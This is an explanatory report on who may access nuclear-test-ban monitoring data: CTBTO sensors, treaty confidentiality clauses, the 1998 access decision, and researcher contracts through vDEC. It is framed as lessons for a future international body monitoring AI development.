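# Public and scientific access to nuclear-test-ban monitoring data, and what it suggests for an AI monitoring body

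## What the monitoring network records and who receives it

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. To check compliance, its member states run a worldwide network of sensors that record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material in the atmosphere. The sensors send their recordings to a data centre in Vienna, which passes them on to governments. Researchers can get some recordings under contract, tsunami warning centres get some within minutes, and the general public gets very little. An international body that checked limits on artificial intelligence development would face much the same choice about how much of its data to release, and to whom.

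### A treaty not yet in force

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organization in Vienna, counts just ten occasions of testing since then, and only North Korea has tested this century.

The treaty is still not binding law. It enters into force 180 days after 44 specified states, all holders of nuclear technology, have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications by July 2026, but any one of the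 44 states can keep it out of force by not ratifying.

The permanent organization that the treaty provides for cannot exist until then. In its place, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, which is what people mean by the CTBTO today. All member states sit in its plenary, which directs policy. A secretariat of nearly 300 people does the technical work on about $130 million a year. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it carries out whatever functions the Commission determines. So the staff who hold the data work under rules that governments set, including the rules on who else may see the data.

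The delay also rules out inspections on the ground. Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test will be able to request an inspection, which the organization's Executive Council will have to approve. For now the CTBTO can only rehearse inspections. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes the latest rehearsal, which ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. The sensor network, however, already runs day and night.

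### Four kinds of sensor

The International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. The treaty lists each facility. During the negotiations, diplomats compared rival designs for the network by how well each would detect a one-kiloton explosion, roughly a fifteenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a manual chapter written largely by staff of the Vienna data centre, describes what the stations measure.

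**Seismic stations** record the motion of the ground. They matter most, because every nuclear explosion since 1980 has taken place underground. The plan has 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request from Vienna. Thirty of the primary stations are arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over as much as 60 kilometres. Combining their signals makes a faint tremor stand out from the background and shows which direction it came from. Each instrument takes about 40 readings a second. Much of what the stations record comes from earthquakes, but they also pick up quarry and mine blasts.

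The only 11 **hydroacoustic stations** record sound in the oceans. Six have underwater microphones moored in the SOFAR channel, a layer of the sea where sound travels extremely far. The other five use ordinary seismometers on steep-sided islands, where the sound becomes a tremor when it hits the coast. These are less effective but much cheaper, so the designers settled for a mixture. The stations also record whales and the airguns that survey ships fire to map the seabed.

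**Infrasound stations**, of which there will be 60, measure sound too low for people to hear. An explosion in the atmosphere would produce a great deal of it, as do volcanoes and meteors. The stations also record a background of microbaroms, long continuous signals that the software discards as noise.

**Radionuclide stations** sample the air for radioactive particles at 80 sites, and 40 of those also sample for radioactive noble gases such as xenon. Of the four monitoring methods, only this one can show that an explosion was nuclear, because some of the substances it detects come only from nuclear fission. Reactors and reprocessing plants also release fission products, but Coyne and colleagues wrote that specialists can tell these apart from the traces of a bomb. This seems to be difficult for xenon. The CTBTO describes the worldwide background of the gas as highly variable, and in 2025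 it was still running three mobile detectors in Japan to understand it better.

Most of this is irrelevant to detecting nuclear tests, but it is the part that seismologists and whale biologists value. Much of the demand for access comes from people with no interest in nuclear tests.

The network is about nine-tenths finished. The CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities out of 337 when it announced Tonga's ratification in July 2026. According to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026), an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica was certified on 5 October, which brings the total to 308 if no other facility has dropped out. All 11 hydroacoustic stations are working. At the end of 2025, work had not begun on 13 stations.

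In 2025 the network's dedicated communications links carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day, including both the recordings and the analyses made from them. A phone could store a day's data, so volume is not what keeps the data from circulating more widely.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

When something shakes the ground in a remote region, the waves reach the nearest primary seismic stations within seconds or minutes. Each station converts the motion into numbers, stamps them with the time from GPS satellites and adds a digital signature so the recipient can detect tampering. The timestamps must be accurate to a hundredth of a second because the differences in arrival time between stations give the location of the source. The data go by satellite, cable or mobile network to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna and should arrive within five minutes of recording.

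Software at the IDC first goes through each station's data separately and picks out anything that looks like a signal. Then comes the harder job of working out which signals, from stations thousands of kilometres apart, belong to the same event. CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, a web guide to the centre's work, gives the timetable for what follows:

1. After one hour, member states receive a first automatic event list, drawn from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. The IDC uses it to decide which auxiliary stations to ask for more data.
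2. After four hours, a second list adds the auxiliary seismic and infrasound data.
3. After six hours, a third list takes in whatever arrived late.
4. Within two days, human analysts have checked and corrected the automatic results, and the IDC issues them as the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

The automatic stage is changing. In 2025 the member states' technical working group agreed that analysts should start from the output of NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that uses Bayesian statistics to find the events that best explain the signals across the whole network. The analysts still make the final decisions about the bulletin.

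The IDC also screens events, using standard criteria to set aside those that look natural. The most effective criterion, according to Coyne and colleagues, compares two measures of an event's size. One, *mb*, comes from waves that pass through the Earth, and the other, *Ms*, from waves that travel along its surface. If an earthquake and an explosion have the same *mb*, the explosion will have the smaller *Ms*. An event with strong surface waves for its *mb* is therefore almost certainly an earthquake, and the IDC can screen it out. The IDC also considers depth, since nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down, as well as whether the event lies offshore and the seismic character of the region.

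Screening removes events that look natural enough, but it does not identify the rest as nuclear tests. A quarry blast may stay on the list as easily as a bomb. Small events are hard to screen because their surface waves can be too weak to measure.

The material goes last to the National Data Centre, the institution that a member state names to receive it. This is often the country's earthquake institute or its radiation monitoring agency. Through a secure account, it can get both IMS data and IDC products. *IMS data* are the raw recordings from the stations. *IDC products* are the event lists, bulletins and radionuclide reports that the centre in Vienna makes from those recordings. The difference matters for every question about access because the bulletin gives only the IDC's conclusion about where and when something happened, and nobody can check that conclusion, or look for an event that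 the IDC missed, without the recordings.

### The slower path of radioactive material

Each day, a radionuclide station sends Vienna one spectrum, a chart of how many gamma rays its detector recorded at each energy. To produce it, the station draws air through a filter, waits for the short-lived natural radioactivity on the filter to die away, and then measures the gamma rays coming off it. Every radioactive substance emits at characteristic energies, so the peaks on the chart show which substances the air contained.

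Sampling, measurement and processing take at least two days, and software then produces an Automatic Radionuclide Report. A specialist's reviewed version is ready about three days after the station collected the sample. But the CTBTO warns that radioactive material can take days or weeks to reach a station, depending on the wind. After an underground test, there may be nothing to collect unless gas leaks out through the rock.

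A spectrum also does not show where the material came from, so analysts have to run a weather model backwards to trace the air that reached the station to the regions it could have crossed. They can also run the model forwards to predict which stations would detect a release from a place that the seismic data have already located. Seismic data give the place and time of an explosion within hours but cannot show that it was nuclear. Proof that it was may come weeks later from a station on another continent, if it comes at all.

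### Who decides what an event was

The secretariat reports the location, time, depth and magnitude of an event, and later any radioactive traces. It never announces, in either process, that a country has tested a nuclear weapon. The treaty leaves the final judgement to states, which the CTBTO calls their prerogative, and the CTBTO stresses that the data belong to them.

The rule makes diplomatic sense because a finding that a test had taken place would amount to an accusation, usually against one of the organization's own members, and international civil servants are badly placed to make it. But it means that each government needs people who can read the evidence. Governments with strong seismological services can form their own view from the raw data. Others have the same right to the data but can make little use of it, and in a dispute they would have to take another government's word.

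It is hard to establish how many of the CTBTO's 188 member states are equipped to judge for themselves. The organization's communications network connects more than 100 centres, a figure that combines National Data Centres and tsunami warning centres. Only 22 states had tsunami agreements at the end of 2025, so perhaps 80 of those connections lead to National Data Centres. Other National Data Centres may use the secure account without a dedicated link, so 80 is a rough minimum.

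In 2022 the secretariat launched National Data Centres for All (NDCs4All) to close this gap. It helps governments name an institution to serve as their centre, supplies computers, and trains staff to use "NDC in a box", a free package of analysis software. By the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO, 17 states had founded or revived a National Data Centre, most recently Somalia and Latvia, and 19 had received equipment. It is less clear whether the new centres analyse any data. The secretariat is still studying how much IMS data they use and interviewing their staff. Computers in countries such as Djibouti and the Solomon Islands are a start, but staff need years of practice to tell a small explosion from a small earthquake.

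Access is much more limited outside the governments. The table shows access as of the end of 2025. The virtual Data Exploitation Centre listed there is the CTBTO's channel for approved research.

| Who | What they get | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | All IMS data and all IDC products, with the first event list after an hour | By right, through a secure account |
| Contracted researchers | Selected IMS data | Free of charge through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre; 28 contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries |
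| Emergency bodies | Data in near-real time for tsunami warning centres; radionuclide measurements can support the response to a nuclear accident | For tsunami warning, an agreement between the state and the CTBTO; 22 states have one |
| The public | Official statements, annual reports and maps of the network; as a rule, neither IMS data nor IDC products | No right of access, though some station hosts publish their own recordings |

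## Why the data are withheld from the public

The general rule that outsiders need special permission to see the monitoring data comes from decisions governments made after signing the treaty. No clause of the treaty itself bars the public from the data as a whole, though several protect particular kinds of information, and one favours open exchange among scientists. For five years before the decisions took effect, the bulletins were open to anyone on the web, and many people read them.

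### What the treaty protects

Article II of the treaty, reproduced in Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), contains two confidentiality rules. Paragraph 6 requires the organization to take "every precaution" to protect what it learns about civil and military activities and facilities. The organization may also request only the data it needs. The duty to protect information makes most sense for inspections, because a team searching a military site for traces of a test would see much that had nothing to do with testing, and the host would want to be sure that the team kept it confidential.

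The rule is harder to apply to sensors that run all day. A recording of an earthquake reveals nothing about a facility, but a recording of the weekly blast at a mine arguably reveals something, and so does a xenon measurement that analysts can trace to a particular reactor. If paragraph 6 is read strictly, the organization would have to withhold almost everything, since it cannot know in advance what somebody will find in a recording. A looser reading would cover only a small part of what the stations send.

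Paragraph 7 requires each state to treat as confidential any data that it receives "in confidence" from the organization, and to use them only in connection with its rights and duties under the treaty. But no clause lists which data the organization provides in confidence. If all of them count, a government can publish nothing that it gets from the organization, but if only data marked confidential count, it can publish the rest. The paragraph does not cover data that a country records at its own stations, because those data do not come from the organization.

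Article IV, on verification, repeats the protection and adds a right of access. States may shield sensitive installations and withhold confidential information unrelated to the treaty. With that exception, all states parties get what the organization collects. Paragraph 14 entitles them to "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data", whether or not they host stations or have their own seismologists. "Open" here means open to governments, and the access clauses neither grant nor remove a public right to the data.

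Under paragraph 10, the treaty's provisions "shall not be interpreted as restricting the international exchange of data for scientific purposes". Seismologists have long relied on this sentence, but it is a weak basis for demanding data, because it rules out one reading of the other clauses without obliging anyone to share anything. It is more useful for defending scientific exchanges, since a government that cites Article II against one has to explain how its reading fits with paragraph 10.

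The best textual argument for secrecy is in paragraph 14(e). It requires the organization to give states all data, raw and processed, and makes each state responsible for using IMS data in line with the confidentiality rules and with paragraph 13, which protects the development of peaceful nuclear energy. The drafters therefore connected confidentiality with ordinary sensor data as well as with inspections, but they did not ban publication. The treaty allows governments to keep all the data closed but requires them to protect only some of it.

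None of these clauses is binding yet, because the treaty is not in force. For now, the Preparatory Commission decides the rules on access.

### The decision of 1998

The Commission dealt with access at its seventh session, in Vienna, which 79 signatory states attended. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Draft decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998) is dated 9 November, the opening day. The final version, the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998), is a single page dated 13 November, when the session closed. The decision seems to have attracted little notice. The CTBTO's summary of the session covered the $74.7 million budget, the choice of stations for noble-gas detectors and the purchase of training equipment, but not the access decision.

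The decision's full title limits it to "the period of the Preparatory Commission", which has probably lasted longer than anyone expected in 1998. Once the treaty enters into force, the first conference of states parties will have to approve the procedures the Commission has drawn up, and it can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The conference could therefore probably open the data without amending the treaty.

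Until then, there are two regular ways to get access. One is nomination by a government. Each member state submits the names of its authorized users through its diplomatic mission or official contact point, according to CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*. These users need not be officials. Coyne and colleagues noted that states may designate staff at other institutes as well as at the National Data Centre, so each government can decide whether to include its university seismologists.

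The other way to get access is a research contract under a policy that member states have approved. CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), an annex to the report of the Commission's fourteenth session, still excludes products for specific verification cases and bulletins that incorporate event screening. The Commission therefore guards the centre's sorting of events into natural and unexplained more closely than the recordings themselves, which suggests that governments worry more about releasing the sorting.

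### A grey zone for governments that want to publish

In March 2011, the CTBTO's network was measuring radioactive material from the Fukushima nuclear accident, but the CTBTO had no mandate to publish the results. This made it urgent to know whether a member state would break a rule by putting the data it received on a public website. In *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*, Butler asked two scientists whose countries had access to the data.

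Lars-Erik De Geer was research director at Sweden's defence research institute and had once run the CTBTO's radionuclide development unit. He believed Swedish law gave his country the right to "do what we want with the data", but he called the data's confidentiality a "grey zone". Gerhard Wotawa, of Austria's weather service, likewise thought Austria had the right to use the data, and his institute later published some of them.

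These were the opinions of two scientists, not formal legal positions of a government, and their grounds differed slightly. De Geer appealed to national law, which governs what a Swedish official may do in Sweden but cannot determine Sweden's obligations to other states. According to Butler, Wotawa's view was simply that Austria could use the data it received.

Both sides have a reasonable case. Paragraph 7 of Article II covers only data received in confidence, and a government can argue that a daily feed open to every member state is not confidential. The treaty is also not in force. A strict reader would answer that the same paragraph limits states to uses connected with the treaty, and a public forecast of fallout from a power station has little to do with nuclear testing. The Commission's own 1998 decision also applies now, even though the treaty is not in force.

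Even with the treaty in force, a state that published data against the wishes of the others would not risk losing its membership, because Article II forbids depriving a state party of it. The consequences would probably be diplomatic. Other governments might complain, or trust that state less with sensitive material. A small country with no tests to hide and a worried population may find those consequences acceptable, which would explain why the boldest readings came from Sweden and Austria.

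### When anyone could read the bulletins

The closed system replaced an open one. In 1976, a Group of Scientific Experts under the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva began work on monitoring a test ban. More than 50 countries took part over two decades, and every report, data format and procedure needed unanimous agreement. North and Stead describe the group's three large trials in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*.

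In the first, in 1984, participants exchanged only measurements, such as wave arrival times, over the telex network that weather services used. The second lasted six weeks and added segments of the recordings, some sent by email. Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the material separately. Their results were so hard to reconcile that the experts came to prefer a single centre.

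Governments had long objected to sending one another continuous recordings in real time. North and Stead credit "rapid political changes" with removing those objections, and the third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 with more than 50 stations. A prototype data centre in Arlington, largely paid for by the United States, processed the data. On 13 January it opened a version of its web page to everyone. The centre distributed its bulletins and the recordings they were based on through the web, by subscription and through an automatic email service.

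By February 2000 the prototype had issued a reviewed bulletin for every day of the trial except for one week in May 1995, when its database failed. The bulletins contained 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. Earthquake agencies used the bulletins heavily. The US National Earthquake Information Center began adding the prototype's measurements to its own bulletin in 1995, and the number of events for which it could give a magnitude rose sharply that year. The International Seismological Centre, which compiles the definitive world list of earthquakes, had fewer left to discover, especially in the southern oceans.

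North and Stead, who worked at the centre, report no diplomatic trouble from five years of openness. That should have been long enough for some to appear, but a technical paper by the people who ran the system is unlikely to record a foreign ministry's complaints.

The International Data Centre in Vienna took over from the prototype centre on 20 February 2000. On 14 April the prototype centre put up a secure web server for products made after the takeover, and a week later it restricted the email service for them too. North and Stead give no reason, but the dates suggest that access was restricted because the work had moved from a trial run by scientists to an organization run by governments, with rules of its own. The new products belonged to the CTBTO, whose member states had adopted their access decision fifteen months before the takeover. Nobody appears to have closed the bulletins because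 something went wrong.

Scientists had expected the data to be withheld. In 1999 the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics (IUGG), the worldwide federation for the earth sciences, met in Birmingham and asked for "open, free, and undelayed access" to all raw and processed waveform data, which are the seismic, underwater and infrasound recordings. In its *Resolutions of the Union and of the Associations* (1999), IUGG quoted paragraph 10 of Article IV and urged the monitoring system to join the international federation through which seismic networks share their recordings.

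After that request failed, the union made a more modest one. IUGG (2003) asked the Commission to set up mechanisms for scientific access "with minimal delay", with near-real-time data only in recognized natural emergencies. The Indian Ocean tsunami struck seventeen months later. Both resolutions covered recordings of waves and the measurements made from them, but not radionuclide data.

The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America want wider access. Their joint *Position Statement on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* supports the "broadest interpretation" of paragraph 10, with open distribution to all potential users. The societies gave a basis for this position in a 1999 statement, reported by the American Institute of Physics, which listed independent scientists, national intelligence and the IMS as the three things that would make the ban verifiable.

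The US National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) called for a vigorous research programme to identify violations and keep false alarms down. Researchers need recordings to do this work. That is probably the most persuasive argument for access to put to a government, since it does not depend on the government valuing other uses of the data, such as whale biology.

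### The reasons for secrecy

Governments have said little in public about why they want the data closed. De Geer spoke in 2011 of "certain member states" that wanted all of it classified, but Butler's report does not name them. Some reasons appear in the treaty or in official statements, and others are inferences from what a government could lose if the data were public.

The best-documented reason is that states reserve the right to judge what an event was. *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, a clause-by-clause analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, sets out the US position that the data centre's conclusions are not authoritative statements about the source of an event. If the centre, in Vienna, published its screened bulletin, newspapers would probably treat the remaining events as a list of suspected tests, although many would be harmless.

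This is a fair argument for withholding the screened bulletin, but a much weaker one for withholding the recordings, which contain no verdict. A government keeps its right to judge when other people can see the evidence, and loses only the advantage of being among the few who have seen it.

Some governments also thought that the data had only one purpose. In *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson 2015), Randy Bell, then director of the data centre, recalled an earlier concern that the data were for test monitoring and "shouldn't be used for anything else". The wording of Article II, paragraph 7 gives that view some support. By Bell's account, the 2004 tsunami changed minds very quickly, but De Geer remembered "years of discussion" before the tsunami data were free. Both may be right, since governments can accept a principle quickly and still argue for years about its terms.

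Another reason is the fear of false accusations. Article IV tells states to refrain from abusing the right of verification, so the drafters were aware of this danger, at least among governments. It is a plausible inference that amateurs and journalists would misread the signals, and a confident mistake can spread widely before a specialist corrects it.

Withholding the data from the public does not stop governments from making accusations. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* recounts that in February 2026 a US official accused China of a secret test and cited an IMS station in Kazakhstan. An official with access can quote whichever recording helps his case. Outsiders who cannot get that recording, or those from neighbouring stations, have to take his word or his opponent's. Publishing the data would lead to more bad analyses, but it would also allow more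 people to spot them. It is unclear which effect would be larger, though there is no sign that false alarms were common in the five years when the data were open.

Host states may also worry that the data could expose their own military and industrial activity. The treaty's confidentiality clauses mention this concern, but they do not make clear how much of the routine data they cover. The worry is easiest to understand at sea, because navies do not usually want their vessels detected. In 1998, CTBTO's *CTBT offers signatory states additional benefits* advertised that the organization's hydroacoustic stations would pick up ships and could help locate submarine accidents.

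Releasing the data could also expose the network's weak spots. Its sensitivity varies from place to place and from day to day, as stations break down or storms raise the background noise. A government with all the recordings could work out where and when a small test would be most likely to escape notice. This reason is an inference, since no official statement cited here gives it.

Both arguments are flawed because the likely adversaries already have the data, all of which go to every member state. The United States, Russia and China can use them to study each other's coasts and look for gaps in the network. Publication would help only the three nuclear-armed states that have not signed the treaty (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and private groups that have no bomb to test.

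The scientists who built the system were also open about its weak spots. *Global Seismic Threshold Monitoring* (1999), from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, describes the institute's software for assessing how well the network can detect seismic events. The prototype centre published the results daily on its open website, and the treaty lists the stations. An evader could learn a lot from those two sources without seeing any recordings.

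Civilian isotope producers have a different concern, which involves radionuclide data. Hospitals use a tracer that comes largely from the fission of uranium in reactors, and the plants that extract it release radioactive xenon. Frequent public measurements might reveal a plant's production schedule or cause alarm over legal, harmless releases. The treaty ties states' use of the data to paragraph 13, on peaceful nuclear energy, but it does not mention isotope plants, so the connection to this concern is again an inference.

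Releasing the data after a delay would address most of these concerns. A six-month-old xenon reading has little commercial value and is unlikely to frighten anyone, but it would still help outside researchers map background levels of the gas. Under paragraph 13, states are also only asked to avoid hampering nuclear development, which is not obviously the same as avoiding embarrassment to a plant's managers.

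The strongest argument for withholding the data may be that a government willing to send continuous recordings from its territory to other governments could still balk at sending them to everybody. The IMS is under the secretariat's authority, but the host states own and operate the stations. If the network lost even a few stations in awkward places because its data were public, the loss to monitoring could outweigh the gain to science. Governments long resisted real-time exchange before the 1990s, and De Geer's remark suggests that some of that reluctance survived.

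The open trial is the best evidence that public access does not deter participation. North and Stead report that participation rose steadily between 1995 and 2000, when anyone could see the results. The number of seismic stations in use did fall after mid-1996, but mainly because the centre stopped using European, North American and Australian stations that were not part of the planned network. However, the trial's participants were volunteers, and the treaty needs stations in specified places, including some in countries that might never have volunteered. The trial is weak evidence of how those countries would respond to public access.

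Closed access may also have been a way to recruit members. The CTBTO's 1998 release presented equal and timely access to data as a benefit of signing, along with better warning of volcanic eruptions and atmospheric turbulence. Access would not have been a privilege of signing if anyone could download the data. It is unknown whether this offer persuaded any country to sign, and it can hardly be a reason to keep the data closed now that nearly every country has signed.

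### Stations that are open anyway

Some of the network's recordings are public because the host country chooses to publish them. The host owns the station, and Article II, paragraph 7 of the treaty restricts only what a state receives from the CTBTO. A country can therefore send one copy of a recording to the CTBTO and put another in a public archive.

Open sharing is most natural at the auxiliary seismic stations. Under the treaty, the organization pays to bring these stations up to standard and to authenticate and transmit their data, but not for their ordinary running costs. The treaty provides for new auxiliary stations only where no suitable ones exist, so many were already used for earthquake research before it was written, and their operators had no reason to stop sharing. Some belong to the Global Seismographic Network, a research network whose recordings anyone can download. Most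 primary stations are arrays, and the organization pays to run them, so their hosts have less of a research tradition to continue.

The centre's own products also reach the public indirectly. Coyne and colleagues, most of whom worked for the organization, explained that the Reviewed Event Bulletin goes to the International Seismological Centre, which includes it in a free public bulletin. They also described a website of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, that as of 2011 offered more than 18 terabytes of seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound recordings going back to 1994. The site also held the Vienna centre's bulletins for 2000 to 2004, so those had become public after a delay of several years.

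There seems to be no published count of how many of the 170 planned seismic stations have open recordings. A count would be a little misleading anyway, because in a dispute it matters whether the stations near the event are open. If only two or three nearby stations recorded a small explosion, a hundred open stations on other continents may be no help.

Even so, the open stations weaken the case for secrecy. When a host already publishes a station's recordings, keeping the copy in Vienna closed neither protects the host nor prevents misreading. The case can also weaken with time. Releasing the old bulletins might have done harm in 2000, but a US defence agency saw no harm in it some years later.

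However, the hosts that publish their data are the ones that object least to publication, so their example does not prove that the others have nothing to lose. It supports letting each host decide for its own stations, which is roughly how the seismic network already works. But neither the seismological bulletin nor the American archive includes radionuclide data, so outsiders who want these data depend almost entirely on what governments and the CTBTO choose to release.

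## How researchers get data through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre

Scientists without an account from their government can ask the CTBTO for recordings through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC). The data are free and are often the only source for underwater sound and infrasound. The rules date from 2000 and 2001, before whale biologists began using the data, when member states had in mind the institutes and companies that would help build the monitoring system.

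### A policy written for contractors

In its early years, the secretariat wanted outside scientists to help improve the network and the data centre, and some of them needed real recordings to do the work. The Commission therefore agreed at its thirteenth session, in November 2000, to let organizations under contract have IMS data and IDC products. Mindaoudou Souley (2021), of the CTBTO, traces the scientific use of the data to that decision. The Commission added detailed procedures at its fourteenth session in 2001, about two decades before the 2022 copy on the CTBTO's website.

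The CTBTO policy covers organizations under contract "to do work for the PTS" (the secretariat), and one condition lets contractors use the data for research on the monitoring system "or for the purposes stated in the contracts". A university that studies whales can therefore qualify if its contract gives whale migration as the purpose, even though it does no work for the secretariat. CTBTO's web guide, *For Researchers and Experts*, relies on the same words and gives whale sounds as an example.

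The secretariat thus turned a rule about contractors into a general scheme for scientific access, apparently without asking member states for a new policy. Under a vDEC contract, neither side pays the other, and the "contractor" does its own research. Using the existing rule avoided a long negotiation, but it left researchers with conditions better suited to commissioned work, such as sending the secretariat an advance copy of everything they publish.

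vDEC itself grew out of hopes for machine learning. CTBTO (2011), a report on ideas from a scientific conference held in Vienna two years earlier, explains the problem that the data centre wanted to solve. Between January 2005 and March 2009, its software put 202,657 events on the third automatic list. After analysts had deleted the false events and added the ones that the software had missed, 142,204 remained. Many of the false events came from combining signals that belonged to different earthquakes. Correcting the lists by hand took more labour than anything else the CTBTO did.

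In 2008, people inside and outside the organization began to think that machine learning could do much of this better. *Machine Learning and Data Mining for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Monitoring*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, suggested that it might also lower running costs. vDEC's planners imagined a shared platform where outside teams could install new algorithms and test them on IMS data.

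The CTBTO report recognized that the terms of access might put people off. It said that academics are "generally not sympathetic" when they cannot get data that already exist, and that they expect to publish freely. Machine learning specialists could also work for banks or advertisers, and the CTBTO had little to offer them except an interesting problem. The report therefore asked for a clear policy on data and publication. vDEC opened to scientists in 2011, but under the contractor policy from a decade earlier.

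### From request to publication

CTBTO's *vDec* web page lists the current conditions. Applicants first check that their project fits the policy and that their employer is willing and able to sign a contract, because the scheme is "as a general rule" for organizations, not individuals. That wording leaves open the possibility of an exception for a researcher without an institution, but the page does not explain when the secretariat would make one.

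The applicant then fills in a web form and sends an email that describes the project and how the data will be used. IDC staff decide whether it is a viable scientific project that fits the policy. CTBTO asks applicants to allow two to four weeks for a reply. The published conditions do not define "viable" or provide for an appeal.

If the staff approve the project, everyone on the research team signs a confidentiality contract, and so does the person legally responsible for the organization. A professor therefore cannot accept the terms alone, and a large university may take longer to sign than the IDC took to reply. The contract names up to three people who may request data. Other team members can presumably work with the data once they have signed, but only the named people may request more or ask the IDC for technical help.

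The IDC delivers the data by hand or through AutoDRM, a system that answers requests automatically. It monitors the automatic requests to make sure nobody takes more than the contract covers. If the team later needs data from another station, the secretariat can propose an amendment.

Before publishing a paper or giving a talk, the team sends the secretariat a copy. Staff have five working days to check that the text is "limited to the reflection of scientific achievements only", a vague phrase that could cover almost anything. If the secretariat raises no objection in that time, the text counts as approved. The procedures do not specify what happens after an objection. The paper must also carry a disclaimer that the secretariat is not responsible for the author's views. The team loses access when the contract ends. The procedures do not mention deleting copies the team already has, though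 the contract may.

Most of the rules of 2000 and 2001 survive, as the table shows.

| Subject | Policy and procedures of 2000–2001 | vDEC web page in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations under contract to the secretariat | Organizations, as a general rule |
| People who may request data | Up to three per contract | Up to three, who must give their nationalities |
| Amount of data | Only what the task requires | Only what the study requires, within limits of time and place |
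| Passing data to others | Contractors should not | Researchers shall not |
| Data in publications | As much as the scientific result requires | Results, but no data in raw form |
| Advance copy | Approved after five working days without an objection | No mention |
| Bulletins that include event screening | Excluded | No mention |
| Products for specific verification cases | Excluded | No mention |

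The three rules that the web page leaves out are probably still in force, since the page refers applicants to the old policy and makes access conditional on that policy's terms. Recent papers still carry the disclaimer, which the page also omits. It is less certain how strictly the secretariat applies the five-day review. *Machine Learning at the CTBTO*, by Le Bras, Russell and colleagues (2011), thanks the director of the data centre "for allowing us to publish this research", but two of its four authors worked for the CTBTO and may have needed permission even without the review rule.

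The 2001 procedures and the web page differ most on publishing data. The procedures let authors print IMS data when a result depended on them, while the web page forbids publishing them "in their raw form". The two are compatible if a paper may include a graph of a signal but not the data file used to draw it, which is probably what the secretariat means.

The requirement to declare nationality seems recent, because it appears in neither the old procedures nor CTBTO's *vDec* page as it stood in May 2025. That page also omitted the three-person limit, which had applied since 2001, so applicants could find it only by opening the annex.

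The ban on screened bulletins matters a great deal to anyone who studies test detection, though little to other users such as whale biologists. A seismologist with a vDEC contract can use an earthquake's recordings to screen it, but cannot use vDEC to find out whether the IDC got the same result. Outsiders can therefore help improve the screening criteria, but have trouble checking how well the IDC applies them.

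### A whale study, step by step

Suppose marine biologists at a university want to know whether blue whales near Diego Garcia, in the central Indian Ocean, call less often than they did ten years ago. The CTBTO's station there has two groups of three hydrophones, one north of the atoll and one south. Each hydrophone takes 250 readings a second, or 21.6 million a day. This rate can capture sounds up to 125 hertz, a range that includes the low calls of blue whales.

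The biologists name the station, the hydrophone and the ten years they want. They should expect to justify each of these, because the IDC supplies only the data a study needs. One hydrophone is enough to count calls, but they need all three in the group to tell which direction the calls come from, so they should decide before signing whether they want to know that too.

Once the contract is in place, one of the three named people requests the recordings. The team writes a program to pick out the calls, checks a sample of its results by ear, and corrects for years when passing ships drowned out distant whales. It then drafts a paper with monthly counts and a few pictures of typical calls, sends the draft to Vienna and waits five working days. The team can publish the program but not the recordings.

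A second team that doubts the result cannot get the recordings from the first, because that would be redistribution. It has to apply to the CTBTO for its own contract and ask for the same hydrophone and dates. The paper must therefore identify the exact hydrophone, since Diego Garcia has six. The second team also needs the first team's program or a full description of it, including how loud a sound had to be to count as a call.

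The IDC would probably agree, since repeating a study is a normal scientific purpose, but the conditions do not guarantee it. The first team would also have to apply again if its contract had ended and it needed more recordings to answer its critics.

### What researchers have done with the data

*Multiple pygmy blue whale acoustic populations in the Indian Ocean* used recordings from the data centre in Vienna. They came from one hydrophone in each of the northern and southern groups at Diego Garcia. The northern recordings ran from January 2002 to March 2014 and the southern ones to August 2018, almost without interruption except in 2007, when fewer than three months survived. The study also used recordings made in 2004 off Crozet, an island group far to the south-west. Blue whale populations sing different songs, so a song that matches no known one may belong to an unidentified population.

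The paper's full title describes only "a possible new population". In its 2022 brochure *Disaster risk management and promoting human welfare*, CTBTO drops the "possible" and credits the network with discovering a new colony. A distinctive song that recurs for years is good evidence of a separate group, but the paper's wording is safer because recordings alone cannot show how many animals there are or whether they breed apart from the others.

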